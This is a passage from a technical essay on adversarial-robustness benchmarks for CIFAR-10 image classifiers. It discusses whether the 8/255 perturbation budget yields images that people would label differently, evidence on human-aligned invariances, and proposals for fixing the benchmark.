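These results are for handwritten digits at nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. The same attack would probably achieve little at 8/255, because it moves one real image towards another, and Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 54/255 apart. But an attack on a robust network only has to produce something that people take for a picture of a dog, so an image can become invalid while it is still far from any real image of the new class.

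There is also evidence on CIFAR-10 that adversarial training makes the image differences a network ignores more like those people ignore. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) constructed pairs of images that a network represents almost identically and tested whether people also found them alike. People matched the pairs in 96% of trials for a ResNet-18 trained on L2 attacks with a budget of 1, but in only 0.17% for an ordinary ResNet-18. The rate was only 39% for a robust VGG-16, so the benefit depends heavily on the architecture. A search aimed at finding pairs that look different to people would be a harder test.

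### A budget slightly too large and a ball far too narrow

On the current evidence, 8/255 is a little too large for some CIFAR-10 images when the network under attack is very robust. The 727 invalid images account for just over a quarter of the record network's errors under attack. At least one person could still identify the original class in each of the other 1,902, so most of the network's errors on those images are real.

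Invalid images matter more near the top of the leaderboard. The record rose by 1.26 points from 2024 to 2025, while 7.3% of the test images were invalid for the earlier network. A new network could gain 1.26 points by keeping the original label on perturbed images that people would label differently, which is the failure Jacobsen and colleagues describe.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the benchmark the images that AutoAttack can make invalid. But the set of such images depends on the network under attack. An image of a horse may look like a dog after an attack on one network and still look like a horse after an attack on another. A fair comparison would need people to check the attacked images for every new network, and researchers adopted the norm ball mainly to avoid that work.

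A smaller budget would reduce the number of invalid images, but it would also leave out even more of the changes that people ignore. A budget of 0.87 would be enough to include the slightly rotated dog and horse, but it would also let an attacker turn every picture the same grey. Leaving out changes that people ignore is a more serious fault than including invalid images, which lower the best network's accuracy by a few points. The L-infinity-trained network that Engstrom and colleagues tested kept only 6% accuracy against the worst combination of a rotation and a small shift.
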